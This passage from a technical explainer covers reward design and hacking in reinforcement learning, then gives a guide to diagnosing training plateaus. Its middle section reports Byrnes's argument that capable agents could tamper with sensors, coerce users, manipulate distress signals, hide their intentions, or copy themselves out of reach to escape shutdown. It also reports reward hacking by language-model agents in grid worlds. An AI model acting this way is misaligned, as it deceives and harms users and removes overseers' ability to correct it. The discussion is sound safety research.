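If the true reward ranks switching highest, followed by going to B, staying put and going to A, a proxy can tie the two worst policies and keep the rest of the order. For example, the returns could be 1 for going to A and staying put, 3 for going to B and 5 for switching. If the proxy instead ties staying put with going to B at a return of $m$, the equation sets the return for going to A halfway between $m$ and the return for switching. All four policies must then tie, because the return for going to A can't be above $m$ and the return for switching can't be below it.

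### What a simplification does to learning

A simplification gives equal reward to some policies that the original reward function ranks differently, so it can create flat regions. This is an inference from the definition, since the theorems are not about learning. Suppose the cleaning robot has time for exactly one room. With true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, choosing the kitchen instead of the attic doubles its reward. With the simpler proxy, it earns 1 whichever room it picks, so the reward variance is zero and there is no gradient.

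The lost distinction may also have been a trap, like the second-best action in Mei and colleagues' three-action example. Lowering that action's reward to the worst action's is a simplification if the agent must commit to one action. This removes the trap, but the agent then gets no extra reward for moving from the worst action to the second best, which would matter if it almost never tried the best one.

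### How much the strict test matters in practice

A hackable pair doesn't have to lead to reward hacking, because the definition counts every disagreement, including ones that training would never uncover. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses of true reward or weight each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats how similar two goals must be for one to stand in safely for the other as an open question.

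Even so, the theorem undermines the common hope that a reward for a narrow task can be harmless without reflecting people's broader values. Such a reward is almost certainly hackable with respect to those values. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before deploying it. They treat a learned reward as a tool for producing a policy in a controlled setting rather than a full statement of what the designer wants.

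### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Sometimes the designer can't write down the true reward. Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions is acceptable. If the agent's situation is just its position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others.

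A smaller version shows why. Suppose a car passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those at the second. The two acceptable routes have a combined return of

$$(x_L+y_R)+(x_R+y_L)=(x_L+y_L)+(x_R+y_R)$$

which is also the combined return of the two unacceptable routes. The acceptable routes therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Adding terms or changing weights won't help, but letting the car's situation include its first turn will, because the reward at the second junction can then depend on both turns.

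Abel and colleagues' algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward for a finite environment, or reports that none exists. It lists the required inequalities between policies and solves them as a linear program. The rewards it finds can take any numerical value. If the designer allows only a fixed, finite set of values, the reward may look simpler, but finding it becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

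Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few situations and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not rare, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about. The analysis also leaves out learning, so a reward that expresses a task perfectly may still be hard to learn from.

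### One signal for a very capable agent

The choice of reward matters more as agents become more capable. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Silver and Sutton (2025) return to this idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that even a single signal, optimised very effectively, may be enough for broad ability, because reaching a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills.

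Silver and Sutton also give a reason to expect plateaus from today's rewards. If a human expert judges an agent's action before seeing its consequences, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling" and would instead use grounded rewards, which measure what happens, such as exam results for a language tutor. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a maths program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. However, a proof checker gives an unusually exact signal, and they acknowledge that earlier agents did not progress from problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones.

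Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already disputed the 2021 paper in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), using the example of a young songbird. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward the better the song sounds. The part that chooses between practising and looking for food should get more reward for practising the worse the song sounds, because a poor singer needs more practice. A single signal can't train both parts. A bird that could plan far enough ahead might practise without the second signal, to improve its future songs, so that signal may only make up for the bird's limits, as in the optimal reward problem. The example is therefore stronger evidence about how to train a limited learner than about what a single reward could produce in principle.

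### Adapting the reward to the user

Silver and Sutton agree that users would find it hard to steer an agent that pursues one fixed signal. They propose a neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward by selecting and combining grounded signals. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then adjusts the network, so a small amount of human input guides a lot of learning. People can correct a wrong reward by trial and error, although Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

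In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that such agents could become extremely capable, but expects them to have dangerous aims. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for satisfied feedback could pressure the user into giving it.

In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that an agent that responds to people's distress would change course before doing much damage, though he stresses that much research remains. Byrnes answers that the agent could manipulate signs of distress too. A clever way of choosing among combinations of signals doesn't help if every available combination leads to bad behaviour.

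Byrnes also doubts that trial and error will keep working. Today a designer can switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and try again. An agent that plans well enough would foresee this and hide its intentions, or copy itself to somewhere the designer can't reach.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem partly supports Byrnes, because almost any combination of signals will misrank some policies. It doesn't show that an agent would find the disastrous policies, and Byrnes supports that claim with examples, not a proof. Experiments on whether more capable agents hack their rewards more have given mixed results, and none involved agents like the ones in this dispute.

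One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities, which would also provide tools for safety. Byrnes expects companies to fix the cheating they can see, but not what an agent conceals. Another reader argued that an agent still too weak to coerce people would learn not to try. Byrnes replied that a chess program can first learn that losing its queen is bad and later discover a winning queen sacrifice. This is a good reply if the agent keeps exploring and learning, but a weaker one if its training has ended.

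Sutton questions whether AI systems need to share human goals. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told a 2023 panel that people live together despite having different goals, and that AI systems might do the same. Byrnes's post rejects a similar argument from a later talk by Sutton, using the example of European colonists, who could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans but gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

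### Whether a good reward could be simple

Byrnes thinks a fairly simple reward might be enough to make an AI system safe, without listing everything people value. People are sometimes kind even when it doesn't benefit them, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which are part of the brain's reward function. In Byrnes's view, these drives are not especially complicated, and much of what people value comes from learning and thinking over a lifetime. Nobody yet knows how to write a simple reward that would work for an AI system. In a later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for research on the problem and allows that no such reward may exist.

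One reader objected that human drives are compatible with many different goals, and that a far more intelligent agent might settle on goals that people would reject. Byrnes agrees that no reward based only on behaviour would stay reliable up to superintelligence, but suspects that human social drives respond partly to what a person is thinking. A reward modelled on those drives might have a short formula, but it would need a reliable way to read the agent's thoughts.

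## Finding the cause of a plateau

When an agent stalls, its designer can often rule out several causes using records the run has already produced. The tests below start with those records, then move to short restarts and finally to new training runs, which take the most compute.

### Comparing training reward with the task metric

The first test is to plot the training reward and the task metric over time, which requires logging the two separately, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends. If the reward rises while the metric stays flat, the agent is either exploiting an error in the reward or overfitting its training problems. If both are flat, the plateau probably has another cause.

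The metric also has to be precise enough to show progress. Verma found that some results changed order when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500, so the smaller test could easily hide a real gain of five points.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress on held-out problems against progress in training reward. The points lie on the diagonal if the two level off together, and below it if the held-out score lags. The paper treats a lag as a sign of reward hacking, but overfitting would look the same. Independently checking the model's answers to the training problems can distinguish the two. Wrong answers that earned reward suggest hacking, while correct ones suggest overfitting.

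Automatic alarms are less reliable. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* flags a run when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. This pattern fits one agent that earned 0.02 points for every step forward and learned to walk in circles. On another task, though, with only three runs per setting, removing the alarm raised average success from 71% to 100%, apparently because the alarm had been prompting changes to rewards that were working.

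A gap between reward and metric can also have more than one explanation. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in small grid worlds with a hidden score for the intended task. In one world, a boat should complete laps but earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow, earning about 22 points of reward but a hidden score near zero.

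Çağatan and Zhao blame the plateau on poor exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. But a larger model that completed laps without this training earned 24 points of reward, with a hidden score of 48. Discovering laps would have raised the reward by only about two points, which suggests that the reward was a large part of the problem.

### Counting rewards that don't differ

With GRPO, the next test is to count the prompts whose answers all get the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead tracks the share of prompts with any variation in reward. It helps to count all-wrong and all-right groups separately, because all-wrong groups call for easier problems, while all-right groups call for harder ones or a check that the answers deserve full marks.

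If a model succeeds 20% of the time on every problem, about 17% of groups of eight attempts will have no variation in reward. If its average success rate is 20% but 60% of the logged groups have no variation, most of the problems are probably either far too easy or far too hard for it.

Larger groups help when success is rare but possible. By Bay and Yearick's approximate rule, getting within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the large-group update takes at least

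$$G\gtrsim\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

answers. With a 5% success rate and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 26.

For an agent such as the simulated car, the designer can reload one situation, run the current policy from it many times and compare the returns.

Variation in reward doesn't guarantee a useful signal. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, even with finer credit assignment, step rewards or an incentive for varied answers. In one test, step rewards based on a more capable model gave a nonzero signal about half the time, but the trained model often repeated characters or words.

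Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, allowed the model to start learning from the original right-or-wrong reward. So when nearly every group fails, easier problems are worth trying before a more complicated reward.

### Scoring each skill separately

Average reward can level off because the agent has mastered one skill and not started on another. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried mixing the hard graphs with equal numbers of a different kind of easy graph, which had either only two branches or very short ones. The training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had learned to solve the easy half but still couldn't solve the hard half.

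If one skill gets worse while another improves, interference is a likely cause. The designer can test this by loading the stalled agent and training it on the weak skill alone. If the weak skill now improves, the other skills were probably interfering with it. This test is more informative than measuring the cosine between the skills' gradients.

If the reward stays at zero, the run's settings may make the task impossible. Verma traces part of a search agent's plateau to its turn limit and the description of its search tool, neither of which is part of the reward.

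### Comparing the best experience with the learned policy

Comparing an agent's best episodes with its current policy helps to separate poor exploration from a failure to learn. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) measures the performance gap between the best episodes and the current policy. A small gap suggests the agent may need to explore more.

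Berseth calls the best behaviour in the agent's records the "experience optimal policy". In an environment without chance, this is the sequence of actions from the highest-scoring episode. Elsewhere, Berseth averages the best 5% of episodes, either from the whole run or from recent experience. The gap for one task is

$$\frac{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{learned}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{start}}}$$

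where the three values are the average returns of the best episodes, the learned policy and the starting policy. A gap of 0 means that the policy matches its best experience, and a gap of 1 means that it is no better than when it started.

The experiments used PPO and DQN (Q-learning with neural networks), with four random seeds each. The environments included Atari games, simplified versions called MinAtar, the survival game Craftax and simulated walking robots. Overall, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. On a representative set of five Atari games, the gap was about 0.68 even when Berseth counted only recent experience. On HalfCheetah, an easy running task, the gap was almost zero.

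More training did not close the gaps between the agents' best episodes and their policies' performance. A novelty bonus raised returns, but it improved the best episodes more than the policy, so the gap grew. Larger networks also had larger gaps. These results suggest that optimisation is a bigger obstacle than exploration in the harder games, though there may be better behaviour that the agents never tried.

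When a run stalls, the designer should rank episodes by the task metric rather than by training reward. If the reward has a loophole, the episodes with the highest training reward may just be the ones that exploit it best.

### How luck inflates the best episodes

When outcomes depend on chance, the best episode overstates what an agent could repeat. Suppose an agent has nothing left to learn, and its returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Its highest return in 10,000 episodes will be about 177 on average.

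Averaging the top 5% reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In this example, the top 5% still average 141. If the starting policy scored 20, the formula gives a gap of 0.34 for an agent that can't improve. If the standard deviation were about half the mean, luck alone would make the top 5% average twice the policy's mean score.

Berseth's stronger test for luck uses versions of MinAtar games with no randomness, where repeating the same actions always gives the same score. In Space Invaders, the best episode still scored far above the learned policy, even when the policy always chose its top-rated action, so luck can't explain that gap. In Breakout, however, the policy came close to the top 5% once it stopped taking random exploratory actions, so much of the gap there was not a failure to learn.

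The evidence for an optimisation problem is therefore good in the deterministic games and weaker where chance matters. A designer can check for luck by training a copy of the agent to imitate its best episodes. If the copy beats the current policy on new episodes, the best episodes contained something the agent could learn. If it doesn't, those episodes may have been lucky, or the imitation may have failed for another reason.

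### Restarting with smaller updates

If the policy changes a lot while the score stays flat, this suggests that the updates are too big or too noisy. Reloading the stalled agent and holding its policy closer to recent versions tests this. Beukman and colleagues' agent started learning again at once when they did so. A second restart with the old settings is needed as a control, because reloading can reset parts of the optimiser and the agent might have improved without the new settings.

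If only the restart with smaller updates improves, the old update size was probably limiting the agent. If neither restart improves, the cause is more likely something else, such as poor exploration or the reward.

### What a fair reward comparison needs

The test that takes the most compute is to change only the reward and train again. It is easy to get wrong, because keeping the same settings usually favors the old reward, which someone has already fitted to the algorithm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight research teams who described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their algorithm learned well.

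In the driving experiments, changing the batch size reversed which reward did better, so each reward needs its own tuning, with the same number of attempts. The size of a bonus can matter as much. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, lowering the weight of a novelty bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 raised success on a small key-and-door task from about 15% to 100%.

A fair comparison also gives both rewards the same total compute, including any training runs used to design them. In the same paper, a one-legged robot averaged a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes with its default reward and 472 with a reward that a language model had refined. But refining the reward could take another 600 episodes. With 1,600 episodes, the robot reached a return of 882 on the default reward.

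Comparisons also need several random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 6.3 points, so a five-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. The final runs should use new seeds, because the best result from a round of tuning is partly due to luck.

Finally, the designer should judge both rewards by a task metric defined independently of them. For the car, this could be the share of trips completed without an accident. The designer should also keep the environment, discount factor and rules for ending an episode the same, and state them in any report. Only one of the ten driving papers in the review fully described its reward, discount factor, ending rules and time step.

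If the reward is a trained network, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) recommends using it to train new policies from scratch. A learned reward can work for the policy that trained alongside it and still fail to train a new one.

### Symptoms and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, task metric doesn't | Reward error or overfitting | Check rewarded training answers independently |
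| Almost every attempt fails | Success is too rare | Add easier problems or hints |
| Almost every attempt gets full reward | Problems too easy, or a loophole | Check the answers, then add harder problems |
| One skill improves as another declines | Interference | Train on the weak skill alone |
| Best episodes far exceed the policy | Poor optimisation or credit assignment, or luck | Imitate the best episodes |
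| Best episodes are no better than the policy, and behaviour is narrow | Poor exploration | Provide examples of better behaviour |
| Policy keeps changing, score is flat | Updates too large or noisy | Restart with smaller updates |
| Score is close to the best known result | Little left to gain | Compare with a strong reference agent |

A run can have several of these symptoms at once, and fixing one cause may expose another.

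### An invented example

Suppose a simulated robot delivers parcels in a two-storey building, and has to take a lift to deliver half of them. The reward adds up points for progress, speed, smooth movement and delivery. The robot is stuck at delivering 40% of the parcels, while a hand-written controller delivers 90%.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and metric | Return rises from 610 to 640, deliveries stay at 40% | The robot earns points without delivering more |
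| Repeated starts | Returns differ from every starting point | The reward isn't flat |
| Separate skills | 78% delivered downstairs, 2% upstairs | The robot can't reliably use the lift |
| Best experience | 100 of 5,000 recent upstairs attempts succeeded | The robot has found the right behaviour |
| Training on upstairs parcels only | Success falls from 2% to 1% | Interference is unlikely |
| Restart with smaller updates | 41% delivered, the same as the control | Update size is unlikely to be the cause |

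The top 5% of upstairs attempts, ranked by deliveries, include all 100 successes, and 40% of the attempts in this group succeeded. The lift was already waiting with its doors open in 30% of the successes and 28% of the failures, so this kind of luck, which the designer suspects is the cause, explains very little.

The designer then compares returns and finds that successful upstairs attempts earned 560 points on average, while failed ones earned 600. A robot that stands outside the lift collects points for smooth movement until time runs out, so training makes successful deliveries less likely.

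To test this explanation, the designer trains new robots with three rewards, tuning each one separately. Each reward gets five new seeds and the same total compute.

| Reward | Downstairs | Upstairs | All parcels (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four terms | 80% | 2% | 41% (4) |
| Progress and delivery only | 81% | 45% | 63% (6) |
| Four terms, but no smoothness points while standing still | 82% | 44% | 63% (5) |

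The simpler reward beats the original by 22 points, with a standard error of about 3. But the repaired four-term reward does just as well, so the plateau came from rewarding the robot for standing still, not from the number of terms.
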